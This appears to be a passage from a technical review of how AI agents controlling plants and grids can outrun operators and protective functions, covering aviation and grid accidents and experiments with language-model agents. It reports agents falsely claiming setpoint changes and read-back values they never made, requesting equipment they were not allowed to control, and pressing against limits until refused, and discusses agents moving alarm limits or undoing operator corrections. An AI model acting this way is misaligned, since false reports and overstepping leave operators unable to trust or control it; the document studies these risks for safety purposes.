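Today's language-model agents can mostly outrun people and protective functions that engineers deliberately made slow. An agent that decides every three seconds can issue 100 commands in the five minutes that a control-room operator might need to respond. Even at 45 seconds per decision, it can issue six. In one of Joo and Kim's live runs, the agent sent a different command ten seconds after the checking program refused its first. While an operator diagnoses a plant upset, the agent can keep changing settings, and it may also undo the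 operator's correction.

Tap changers are vulnerable for a similar reason. An agent that detects low voltage may correct it several times with other equipment before the tap changer's delay ends. If the voltage is still low at that point, the tap changer adds its own correction, and the combined effect may be too large. Hatziargyriou and colleagues mention a real case, without AI, in which transformer tapping and capacitor switching, both governed by timers, interacted and made the voltage oscillate after an outage had weakened part of a network.

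A language-model agent is unlikely to outrun a fast trip, because an underfrequency relay can act before a typical model call has finished. *Classification of power system instabilities* puts short-term grid effects at 10 to 20 seconds and long-term ones at a few minutes. An agent would make only a few decisions during a short-term disturbance but dozens during a long-term one. Vyas and colleagues likewise find their agents' response times acceptable for supervisory control but too slow for processes with strict real-time limits.

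Learned controllers could be an exception. One with a two-millisecond cycle could send 50 commands during a relay's delay of a tenth of a second. This speed would make little difference in a boiler, because water cannot heat up that quickly. But solar inverters and grid batteries connect through power electronics, and Hatziargyriou and colleagues report that the controls of these electronics work within microseconds to milliseconds. A fast agent controlling this equipment might do harm before a deliberately delayed relay acted.

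*Program Distillation* (2026) describes turning a language model's skill into a program that runs without further calls to the model. An agent with permission to install such a program could then act faster than the model's speed would otherwise allow.

A fast controller can also become slow without warning. When four other programs shared a processor core with one of the networks that Chen and colleagues tested, the network's median response time rose from about 0.3 milliseconds to 5.3 seconds, and it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. Giving it real-time priority solved the problem, but if a plant's operators overlooked that setting, the controller would act on readings several seconds old.

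### How fast protection can still fail

Fast protection does not help against a harm it does not measure. The boiler's high-limit control cannot detect that the hospital's wards are cold. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, project policy set the limits on coating thickness and on how quickly the power could rise, but the machine's interlocks did not enforce them. In Joo and Kim's plant, a status flag could show normal operation during an abnormal cycle in the drying unit.

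Checking that a setpoint lies within its permitted range does not close this gap. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) includes a simulated reactor in which a setpoint can pass that check but be impossible for the process to reach safely. As deposits build up on the cooling surfaces, the cooling valve opens further to compensate. Once it is fully open, the operator or agent has to reduce the inflow, and a temperature setpoint that was safe a month earlier may no longer be achievable.

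Wear can cause damage without any single reading crossing a limit. An agent that makes hundreds of small adjustments may wear out a valve that would have lasted for years under a controller that moved it less often. A safety instrumented system should have its own valves, which these adjustments would not wear directly. But an agent could still slow the trip by running the process in a way that leaves more deposits on the safety system's valves and sensors. By Dearden's figures, a trip designed to the half-time rule stays fast enough for ten years if it slows by 7% a year, but for only five if it slows by 14%.

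Protection can also fail if the agent can change the protection's limits. In the worked example, moving the trip point from 8 to 12 °C would cut the remaining time from 85 seconds to about 35, which is less than the 70 seconds the trip needs. Alarms are more exposed than trips. Bridges and colleagues point out that alarms displayed by the ordinary control system are not independent of it, so an agent with write access to that system might be able to move an alarm limit even if it cannot change the trip. An agent told to reduce nuisance alarms might widen the limits without any bad intent.

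Bridges and colleagues also don't rely on operators to correct an upset that their own mistake started, because whatever caused the mistake may still be affecting them. The same reasoning applies to an agent that monitors the results of its own commands. If it has misunderstood the plant, it will probably misread the warning signs too.

Finally, a trip can work correctly and still cause the accident that matters to the public. Underfrequency relays protect the grid by cutting off some of its customers. When a generator trips, the remaining generators must make up the lost power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, lists generator disconnections among the interacting causes of the Iberian blackout. Joo and Kim's plant recorded a smaller cascade of equipment stops at low airflow, which began with a humidity reading stuck at zero.

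In such cases, the plant needs a gentler correction before it reaches the trip point, such as reducing output or moving the load elsewhere. A faster trip would not help. These corrections often depend on operators and slow automatic functions, which are the layers a language-model agent can outrun.

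## Investigations of earlier automation that acted too often or too fast

Accident investigators have documented several cases in which automation simpler than modern AI acted before people or protective devices could stop it. The equipment followed fixed rules and left detailed records, so investigators could work out which commands it gave, how often it repeated them and why the protection failed. The best-documented cases come from aviation and electricity grids.

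### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a false sensor reading led a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

MCAS read the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle became too steep while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

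A single MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds, at 0.27 degrees per second. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS activated again if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds after they released the switches. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, so two activations could move the stabiliser by almost 5 degrees if the pilots had reversed little of the first.

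The main protection was the pilots' reaction. The US House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft found that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. MCAS moves the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and completes the full 2.5 degrees within ten.

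Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, concluded in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash that the assumptions about how pilots would respond were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. Boeing had also not fully reviewed the other cockpit warnings that a false reading would set off. These two errors had made it seem acceptable for MCAS to rely on one sensor. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived.

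Pilots could also stop MCAS with cut-out switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, used the switches and landed safely. The crew on the fatal flight had several warnings to deal with at once, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. When the motor had power again, MCAS activated once more.

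In November 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered the changes that allowed the aircraft to fly again. The revised software compares both sensors, disables MCAS if they disagree, and allows only one activation each time the angle becomes too steep. It also limits the stabiliser's final position so that pilots can still control the aircraft with the control column alone. The old software limited the size of each command but not their combined effect.

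A longer wait between commands would have given the pilots more time but would not have fixed this fault, because the aircraft's faulty sensor kept showing a steep angle as the nose dropped. In the hospital example, by contrast, the far sensor eventually showed the effect of the agent's corrections.

### The Eastern Interconnection oscillation of 2019

On 11 January 2019, one steam turbine in Florida caused power swings throughout the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised grid that serves most of eastern North America. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids, traced the problem to a bad connection in an equipment cabinet and described the disturbance in *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019).

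The turbine had a control function to stop it from spinning too fast. The function compared the power entering as steam with the electrical power leaving, and if the two differed by 20%, it closed valves that cut off the steam. The bad connection made the electrical output look much lower than it was, so the controller closed the valves. With both values near zero, the apparent imbalance disappeared, and a timer reopened the valves. Power then rose and the false imbalance returned. This cycle repeated about every four seconds for 18 minutes, or roughly 270 times.

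Engineers call this a forced oscillation, a swing kept going by a periodic input. The turbine's output swung by about 200 MW from peak to trough at 0.25 Hz, and power flows as far as New England swung by about 50 MW. The swing spread because a large grid has natural frequencies at which its regions swing against each other, and one of them was close to 0.25 Hz. Florida is also a sensitive location for that natural swing. NERC found that the grid damped this natural swing well, which prevented a stronger resonance. Even so, the voltage swing at one 230 kV substation grew from about 4 kV to 8 kV while the turbine's swing stayed constant, and NERC could not explain why.

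The plant's safeguards did not help. Three devices calculated the turbine's output and the control system required two of them to agree, but all three used the same faulty voltage signal. The protective relays used a different signal, which was correct and so did not trigger them. An alarm for the imbalance function went off, but the operators could not see it. They were investigating other alarms when they noticed the valves opening and closing. They could not find the cause or regain control, so the plant superintendent decided to shut the turbine down.

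Operators elsewhere on the grid noticed the oscillation quickly, but nothing they did helped to end it. Their shared hotline was out of order, so they called each other one at a time and passed on some wrong information. Some took generators off automatic control, which had no effect. Towards the end, several considered shutting down larger generators for safety. They confirmed the source only several hours after the oscillation had stopped.

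NERC recommended that such a control function shut the turbine down if the fault persists, and that turbines be designed so that no single failed measurement can make them behave abnormally. It also called for tools that detect oscillations in real time and for clearer instructions to operators. PJM (2021), a large US grid operator, later advised plant and grid operators to contact each other as soon as they notice a generator's output swinging.

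NERC also recommends that turbine controls not use a reset timer whose period is close to that of one of the grid's natural swings, which generally means avoiding periods of 1.25 to 10 seconds. A language-model agent could easily fall into this range. If it alternated between two settings every two seconds, it would complete a cycle every four seconds, as the Florida turbine did, though it would need to control a comparable amount of power to have a comparable effect. Slowing an agent down is not always safer, because going from a decision every quarter of a second to one every two seconds would bring its cycle into the range NERC advises against.

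The turbine's measured output had spiked every few weeks since August 2018. These spikes were a warning, but they were too rare for anyone to treat them as a serious fault.

### AI data centres as a periodic load

A periodic input to the grid can come from normal operation as well as from a fault. When a data centre trains a large AI model, its processors alternate between calculating and exchanging results, and they draw less power during the exchange. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) simulated the effect on simplified models of two grids, one in western and one in north-eastern North America.

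In their model, the power drawn by training drops by an average of 30% during each exchange, and the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. A gigawatt of training would therefore swing by about 300 MW, more than the Florida turbine did. The grid's oscillations could become stronger when the power fluctuations stayed within a narrow range of frequencies or when individual data centres were larger. Spreading the data centres out could also make the oscillations worse, by exciting several of the grid's natural swings.

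These data centres are electrical loads, and the AI models inside them make no decisions about the grid. The simulation is still relevant to AI agents because a grid reacts the same way to a periodic change in power whatever causes it. It suggests that if copies of one agent adjusted batteries at hundreds of small sites on the same schedule, their combined output could act as one large periodic input. Varying the schedule from site to site would spread the changes over time. Ko and Zhu had no public measurements from the new generation of data centres, so they based their power profiles on published studies of AI workloads and processors.

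### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after rising voltage disconnected one group of generators after another. The European grid operators' association set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), experts from two unaffected grid operators chaired the panel.

Reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy, was central to the blackout. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines tend to supply it. Reactive power does not travel far well, so operators need equipment that can absorb it close to where the voltage is rising.

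A forced oscillation also played a part in this case. Bialek (2026) reports in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that it began at 12:03, at 0.63 Hz, and that investigators linked it to the controls of a renewable power plant. A slower swing between distant parts of the European grid followed at 12:19. Operators reconnected ten transmission lines, reduced exports to France and changed the operating mode of the direct-current link between the two countries. These steps reduced the load on Spain's lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range.

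Experts disagree about how well these steps worked. ENTSO-E's panel judged that they damped the oscillations. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, found damping close to zero in the periods it analysed and concluded that operators had treated the symptoms but not the cause. Both companies own power stations whose voltage control the investigation examined, so they have a stake in its findings.

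EPRI also counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage. Control rooms typically use software that reassesses the grid's security every 5 or 10 minutes, and rapid switching can outpace it. Spread evenly between 9:00 and 12:32, 100 actions would average one about every two minutes, or several between runs of the software. No public document establishes which tools Spain's operators had. An AI agent that switched equipment every few seconds would make far more changes between runs.

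The times below for the collapse itself come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides on the panel's findings, and from Power Magazine.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
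| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| By 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the system collapses |

### How automatic responses raised the voltage

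Spain's large renewable plants generally ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, express the relationship as:

change in reactive power = change in output × tan(arccos(power factor))

At a power factor of 0.98, the multiplier is about 0.2, so the plants stopped absorbing about 100 megavolt-amperes of reactive power (MVAr) when they reduced their output by 500 MW. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr when it tripped. The changes in output over 48 seconds therefore removed more than half as much absorption as the loss of this major transformer.

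Some of these plants had no limit on how fast their output could change. ENTSO-E found that a new output setpoint at such a plant could change the voltage about as quickly as switching a piece of grid equipment. This part of the blackout most resembles an accident that an AI agent might cause. An agent that managed many solar plants and responded to electricity prices could shift the voltage across a region within seconds, even if each setpoint it sent was permitted.

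Protective devices then made matters worse. A plant's overvoltage relay disconnects it to prevent damage, but the grid then loses whatever reactive power the plant was absorbing. The lines that carried its output also become less loaded, which raises the voltage further. In Albustami and Taha's model, one plant's trip immediately pushes another plant's relay to its threshold if:

S × Q ÷ n ≥ h

Q is the absorption lost in the trip, S is how strongly that loss raises the grid voltage near the other plant, n is the ratio of that plant's transformer, and h is the margin left before its relay acts. Each trip raises the voltage, which reduces h at the remaining plants, so a smaller loss can disconnect the next one. The second group of plants disconnected 19 seconds after the Granada transformer, and the third about a second later.

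Many plants disconnected while the transmission voltage was still below Spain's maximum of 435 kV. At Granada it was 417.9 kV. One reason is that relays often measure voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it can be higher relative to its normal level. For example, if a transformer's tap was set to a ratio of 0.95 when the grid voltage was lower, a transmission voltage 4.5% above normal becomes 10% above normal inside the plant. The panel also found relays set to trip below the required voltage, and some that tripped instantly when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass.

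ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports voltages of about 430 to 434 kV at one of the Badajoz connections shortly before the trip there. These were very close to the maximum, so even correct relay settings would have left little margin.

### Why slower controls and defence plans did not stop it

Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but much of it needed a person to switch it on. During the oscillations, when the voltage was low, operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators did not have time to connect the rest. Transformer tap changers were also too slow, according to Bialek.

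Albustami and Taha report the panel's conclusion that manual control could not have worked in the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that reacts automatically to voltage, such as generators' own regulators and fast electronic devices, could have limited the rise. Bialek counts ten conventional power stations providing this support, fewer than usual, and few of them were near the solar plants in the south-west. Some conventional generators also absorbed less reactive power than the grid operator's reference values. The rules did not specify how quickly these generators had to respond.

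The Iberian cascade began with high voltage, but the last defence was underfrequency load shedding, which cuts off customers to make up for a shortage of generation. By the time the frequency fell, Spain had lost more than 2 GW of generation and was falling out of step with its neighbours. Bialek finds that cutting off customers tended to raise the voltage further, because it reduced the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power. Some load-shedding schemes also disconnect customers' rooftop solar panels, which removes generation when it is already short.

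Load shedding worked as designed in both countries. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, likewise reported that its defence systems had activated as planned but could not contain an incident of this kind. In the panel's simulations, more heavy rotating generators would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised either. Such generators slow changes in frequency, but the cascade disconnected plants too quickly for that to help.

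The voltage also rose too briefly to count as a voltage violation under Europe's incident classification, which requires it to stay above the limit for more than 30 seconds. It stayed above 1.1 times the normal voltage for 16 seconds, according to the panel's full final report (2026). The earlier oscillations did not meet any of the classification's criteria, and NERC's classification of grid events did not cover the 2019 oscillation either. A monitoring system that counts only long disturbances could therefore miss much of what a fast controller does.

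Spain has since begun to let renewable plants help control voltage. The panel made several voluntary recommendations. It advised grid operators to switch shunt reactors automatically, check plants' protection settings and smooth out rapid changes in output. It also advised that defence plans respond to fast changes in voltage, in addition to falling frequency.

Most of them call for more automation, so the blackout does not support a general rule that automatic controls should act more slowly. Changes in output were too fast for the rest of the grid, but voltage control was too slow. Albustami and Taha tested a tool that predicts which plants will trip next and searches for a fast correction. On four test grids, it found a correction that worked in every case it classified as correctable. The tool requires the relays' settings and voltages, which grid operators often lack.

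### The Aurora generator test

In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory deliberately damaged a diesel generator by sending commands to its control equipment. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored the test, known as Aurora, to find out whether commands alone could cause physical damage. A video of the shaking, smoking machine became public later that year.

The generator had working protection, but protective devices on a grid often wait briefly before they act. According to the public account of the test, commands could do damage within such a delay. An AI agent with access to equipment that can be damaged this way could do the same by accident. Even a language model that responds slowly could cause such damage if a single decision set off a series of rapid actions.

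NERC alerted utilities to the problem in 2007. In October 2010 it issued a formal recommendation and required them to report regularly on their progress until they finished. The measures combined better protection engineering with tighter physical and electronic access to control equipment. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to deny it access to such equipment, or to have an independent device check that a command is safe before carrying it out, because a trip that reacts to the damage would come too late.

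Aurora was an experiment designed to cause harm, so it provides no evidence about how often harmful commands occur by accident. Unlike in the 737 MAX and Florida turbine cases, the harm did not require a misread sensor, because the commands were harmful even though the equipment carried them out correctly.

### What carries over to AI agents

None of these cases exactly matches the hospital example, in which an agent overcorrects because it cannot yet see the effect of its earlier changes. MCAS and the Florida turbine repeated their actions because a measurement was wrong, and the Iberian generators disconnected because each trip made the next more likely. The closest parallel is the Spanish operators' switching, which may have been faster than their software could assess its effects. The evidence for overcorrection under dead time therefore comes more from control theory, and from cases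 such as the transformers and capacitors whose timers interacted and made the voltage oscillate.

The 737 MAX and the Florida turbine support the narrower claim that an automatic system that repeats an action on a timer, without checking whether the action has helped, can keep going for longer than people need to work out what is wrong. This does not depend on how the system chooses its actions, so it should apply to AI agents as well. Remedies that restrict the commands themselves should also carry over. A program outside the agent could allow one activation per event or cap the total movement, as Boeing's revised software does, without using any information about why the agent issued the command.

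An agent's response to the same faulty sensor would be harder to predict. A language model might compare the reading with other instruments, detect that its last ten commands had not worked and stop, or it might generate a plausible explanation for the reading and continue. MCAS would respond identically to identical inputs, so engineers could reproduce its behaviour in a simulator and test the repair. A language model might make the harmful choice in one run out of a hundred, which a short series of tests could easily miss.

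The cases are also weak evidence of how likely such accidents are, because investigators study accidents and not the far larger number of hours in which automation works. Estimating a rate requires other data. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. It based this estimate on the size of the fleet, the hours it would fly, and assumptions about how often sensors fail and how often pilots cope. A similar estimate for AI agents would require the number of agents that can write to control systems, the hours they run, and how often they issue a harmful series of commands.

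## Experiments in which AI agents change plant settings

Several research groups have let AI agents run real or simulated plants and recorded every command. In most of these experiments, a separate program checked each command before it reached the equipment, so the experiments are weaker evidence about agents that run without such a check.

### A working air-handling plant

Joo and Kim ran the most realistic experiment, because their agents changed setpoints on commercial equipment in daily use. The plant, at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, supplies very dry air to a test chamber. A rotor containing a drying material removes moisture from the air. About two thirds of the dried air then passes a cooling coil, electric heaters and a humidifier on its way to the chamber. The rest is heated to about 130 °C and drives the moisture back out of the rotor. These parts affect each other,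 so an agent that has to warm the chamber could try changing several setpoints, including the chilled-water setpoint.

The researchers made 14 live runs with two tasks. The first task concerned the dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense. GLM-5.2, a model with about 750 billion parameters that anyone can download, attempted both tasks. The closed model gpt-5.6-sol attempted only the first.

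| | Dew-point task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C | Warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, to within 0.3 to 0.9 °C above its starting level |
| Setpoint the agent could change | Humidity, from 3% to 7% | Supply-air temperature, from 15 to 21 °C |
| Runs | 8 | 6 |
| Runs that reached the target band | 8 | 4 |
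| Time from the first command to the band | 15 to 21 minutes | 57 to 65 minutes |

The agent received its goal at the start and a prompt to continue every ten minutes. Each command it sent had to pass four checks in order:

1. The setpoint must be on the list for that run.
2. The new value must lie within the permitted range.
3. No person may have changed the plant's settings recently.
4. The change must satisfy the plant's own rules for automated changes, which set absolute limits, a step limit, hourly and cumulative change limits, and a waiting time.

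If a command passed, the checking program wrote the value to the plant and read it back. It logged every command, accepted or refused. Five refusals in a row ended the run, and after each run another program restored the original setpoint. The third check should stop an agent from undoing an operator's correction, but nobody else changed the plant's settings during the runs, so the experiment did not test this check.

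### What the agents asked for

The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. One night, an agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, detected that the dew point was nearing the top of the band, and lowered the setpoint to 5.5%. Unlike the hospital agent, it made this correction before overshooting.

Both failures were temperature runs that began on weekdays, when other users' experiments had left the chamber warmer than its resting temperature. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes. Joo and Kim conclude that neither run shows whether the agent could have reached the band.

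The four successful temperature runs are also hard to interpret. Raising the supply-air temperature by 1 °C eventually warms the chamber by 0.15 to 0.2 °C, with a time constant of about three hours. If the chamber responds as a simple exponential, about 28% of the effect appears in the first hour. A change of 3 °C, the cumulative limit, would then warm the chamber by less than 0.2 °C in the first hour, but it warmed by at least 0.3 °C in about an hour. The chamber may already have been warming for other reasons, or it may respond faster at first than the three-hour figure suggests. The researchers made no comparison runs in which they deliberately left the setpoint alone.

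The checking program refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it, or 41%. Fifteen of these were for a setpoint the agent was not allowed to change in that run, nine exceeded the cumulative change limit, and one exceeded the step limit. The agents sent two more commands for setpoints the plant does not make available at all.

Many of the refusals were due more to missing information than to bad judgement. The researchers had not told the agents which setpoint they could change or how far, so the agents had to find out from the refusals. Eleven of the 15 commands for the wrong setpoint were for the chilled water, which, according to the plant's documentation, should be adjusted together with the supply air. An agent that knew the rules would probably have sent fewer such commands. But the chilled-water commands also show that good knowledge of a plant can lead an agent to try to adjust equipment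 that its owners never meant it to control.

The nine commands over the cumulative limit are more relevant to overcorrection. Ten minutes after a change to the supply air, only about 5% of the final effect has reached the chamber, so an agent that relies on the thermometer would see almost no change. In one temperature run, the agent had already raised the supply air temperature by the full 3 °C allowed and kept asking for more until five refusals ended the run. These requests were not clearly wrong, because 3 °C would eventually have warmed the chamber by about 0.5 °C and the goal was 0.6 °C. But waiting would have brought the chamber into the target band if nothing else had been cooling it.

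The checking program never refused a command for coming too soon after the last one. This is weak evidence that agents pace themselves well, because the ten-minute prompts already spread out much of their activity. If a command broke both the cumulative limit and the waiting time, it may have been counted only under the cumulative limit.

The experiment was very unlikely to cause an accident, because changing the supply air setting from one end of its permitted range to the other would have warmed the chamber by only about 1 °C. No run tested an agent without the checking program, so the effects the refused commands would have had are unknown.

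### Reports of changes that never happened

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes it had not made. In one temperature run, GLM-5.2 sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes during that time. For four of them, it also gave a value it had supposedly read back from the plant. Twice it found that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant.

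Joo and Kim also compared the agents' factual claims with the data the agents had just received. Depending on the run, 24% to 68% of GLM-5.2's claims had no support in that data. The share was 4% to 19% for gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's measurements before every answer. One of the two AI judges that scored the claims was gpt-5.6-sol itself, but the other judge's figures for each run were very similar.

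GLM-5.2 did somewhat better in two runs where the prompts included the current readings and the software asked again whenever the agent answered without using a tool. The unsupported share was 31% to 38% in those runs, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without these measures, but the two runs were also shorter.

Such errors matter for control because an agent that believes it made a change when it didn't will wait for an effect that cannot arrive. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a valid write to a controller may not have a lasting physical effect, so an agent can also be wrong about the result of a command it did send.

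The three-hour run did no harm because the chamber was only slightly off its target. If a reactor had been overheating, an operator reading the same reports could have believed that the agent was already dealing with the problem. Joo and Kim therefore recommend treating the checking program's log, rather than the agent's account, as the record of what happened.

### Whether agents look up what they need to know

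An agent could avoid some overcorrection by looking up the dead time in the plant's manual, but a second part of the same study suggests that agents often won't do so. Joo and Kim replayed nine situations from the plant's records to four downloadable models, the smallest of which had 9 billion parameters. In each situation there was a plausible mistake to make, such as attributing a stop to a fault when the equipment's automatic control had caused it.

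When the prompt gave only the names and units of the measurements, the models avoided the main mistake in about 61% of trials. When it also included a text about the plant, they avoided the mistake in 80%. The text largely stated the answers to some of the tasks, so the gain is stronger evidence that the models used the information they were given than that they reasoned better.

The researchers then removed the text from the prompt and gave the models a search tool for the plant's documents. The models used the tool in only 21 of 108 trials. Their average score was 0.60, compared with 0.78 with the text in the prompt and 0.57 with neither the text nor the tool.

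One of the replayed incidents was an abnormal oscillation in the drying unit, which the plant's staff had stopped by switching the unit from automatic to manual. The models earned full marks for naming this remedy when the prompt contained the lesson, but only 41% of the marks when the lesson was available only in a searchable journal. An agent that encounters an oscillation during live operation may therefore miss a remedy that is already in the plant's records.

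### Fault recovery in a simulated mixing unit and reactor

Vyas and colleagues tested a different design, in which the agent rehearses each correction in a simulation before it acts. They divided an operator's work among six programs and used a language model for only two of them, with an optional third use:

- A monitoring program compares the plant's readings with normal operation and detects faults. It uses statistics, not a language model.
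- A planning agent, which is a language model, chooses a route from the faulty state to an acceptable one.
- An action agent, also a language model, turns the plan into valve and pump commands or new setpoints.
- A simulation program tries these out on a digital twin, a computer model of the plant.
- A validation program rejects any proposal that would break an interlock or operating limit, take too long, overshoot too far or move the equipment too fast or too often.
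- A reprompting program sends the reasons for a rejection back to the agent responsible. It can use fixed templates or a language model.

If the agents find no acceptable correction in the time available, a conventional fallback takes over. The reactor tests allowed five retries. Vyas and colleagues counted any run that ended with the fallback as a failure, even if the plant kept working.

The first simulated plant was a mixing unit with four tanks, and the researchers tested five faults ten times each. GPT-4.1-mini recovered from the fault in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. The paper's totals include ten more runs per model, which may be the trials without a fault. Both models were small, and newer ones would probably do better.

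Many of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were unnecessary actions. When a pump was weakened, the correct response was to use a bypass. The planning agent had already chosen one, but the action agent often switched on the main pump as well. In these runs, 71 of the action agent's 184 commands to switch something on were for equipment that should have stayed off. Across all the faults, neither model left out a device that the plan required.

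The second plant was a chemical reactor with three conventional controllers, and the agents could change the setpoints for temperature, liquid level and inflow. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. When deposits reduced the cooling, the agents could recover by reducing the inflow, although this lowered production somewhat.

GPT-4o-mini had the most trouble with a cooling valve stuck nearly closed, succeeding in only four of ten runs and using up all its retries in most of the others. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded every time but typically needed about two retries. A real reactor would keep heating up during these attempts, so the handover would need a deadline based on the process safety time as well as a limit on retries.

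Calls to the model took up only a small part of each recovery, so a faster model would not speed up this design's control loop much. Replacing the model would therefore be less likely to destabilise a slow process than with an agent that acts directly.

The design also prevents some overcorrection because, after an approved change, the monitoring program ignores the expected disturbance unless a reading crosses a hard safety limit. In the reactor runs, the agents typically had to intervene only once. The design is sensible, but the experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents that make repeated corrections. The digital twin can test corrections only against faults that engineers have modelled.

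### When the plant does not wait for the model

An earlier paper in this line of work, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used real equipment, which, unlike a paused simulation, keeps running while the agents decide what to do. The agents had to hold two small laboratory heaters at a target average temperature while a fan cooled one of them. A language model proposed power settings for both heaters, and other agents checked the settings and sent poor ones back.

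A decision took 34 seconds on average on the real heaters, and sometimes more than 70, compared with about 12 seconds on a digital twin. The researchers explain that the real heaters kept running on the old settings while the model worked. By the time a rejected proposal came back for revision, the temperatures had changed and the new readings conflicted with what the model had expected, which led to more revisions and further delay. An agent that is fast enough in a paused simulation may therefore be much slower on the real plant.

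A conventional controller was more accurate than GPT-3.5 in both setups. On the real heaters, its average error was 0.76 degrees, compared with 1.03 for GPT-3.5. On the digital twin, its average error was 0.21 degrees, compared with 0.62. The gap was smaller on the real heaters despite the longer delay, but the setups differed in too many other ways to conclude that the delay was harmless.

The language model also misjudged how large an effect its settings would have. In one comparison, the heaters should have warmed by about half a degree between the third and thirtieth seconds, but the model predicted almost four degrees. Overestimating the effect in this way tends to make an agent correct too little. The opposite error makes it correct too much, which raises the gain of the control loop without anyone having chosen to.

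Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, came closer to observing a swing. They let GPT-4o set the heater and fan of a greenhouse about half a metre wide with a live plant inside. In the simplest version, the prompt gave the target, current and outside temperatures, but none of the model's earlier commands. All versions followed a changing target when they could use the fan as needed.

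Some versions could test settings on a predictive model before choosing, but a few of these still oscillated once the temperature was near the target. Rasheed and colleagues do not report the size or cause of these oscillations, so they are only weak evidence that overcorrection occurs on real equipment.

In another case, the model was supposed to base its decision on records of an earlier experiment but failed to retrieve them. The box needed to be 2.6 degrees warmer. The model set the heater to 75% and also switched on the fan, which is the box's main means of cooling, citing historical data it did not have. A check that each setting was within its permitted range would have accepted both.

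### Learned controllers on simulated power grids

Researchers have tested learned controllers most systematically on simulated power grids. Many of them use Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE that normally advances in five-minute steps. The controller can switch lines, rearrange connections within a substation or change generators' output. If a line stays overloaded for too many steps, the simulator disconnects it, which can overload other lines and end in a blackout.

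In Grid2Op, a controller that acts on a line or substation must wait several steps, a period called a cooldown, before acting on it again. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) explain in *RL2Grid* that limits on repeated switching reduce wear, and they mention a debate about how often equipment can switch safely. The controller in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) receives the cooldown times as part of its input, so it can account for them.

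The waiting time between changes applies to each piece of equipment, not to the grid as a whole. In a 2026 competition based on Grid2Op, it was three steps, or 15 minutes. A controller could still rearrange one substation and switch one line in each of three regions at every step, or up to six switching actions every five minutes.

Marchesini and colleagues also tested the effect of making a controller stay idle while every line on the grid was below 95% of its capacity. They trained three standard learning algorithms with and without this rule. The table gives the average share of a simulated month that each controller kept the grid running.

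| Simulated grid | Algorithm | Free to act at any time | Idle below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | DQN | 7% | 86% |
| 14 substations | PPO | 74% | 99% |
| 14 substations | SAC | 17% | 56% |
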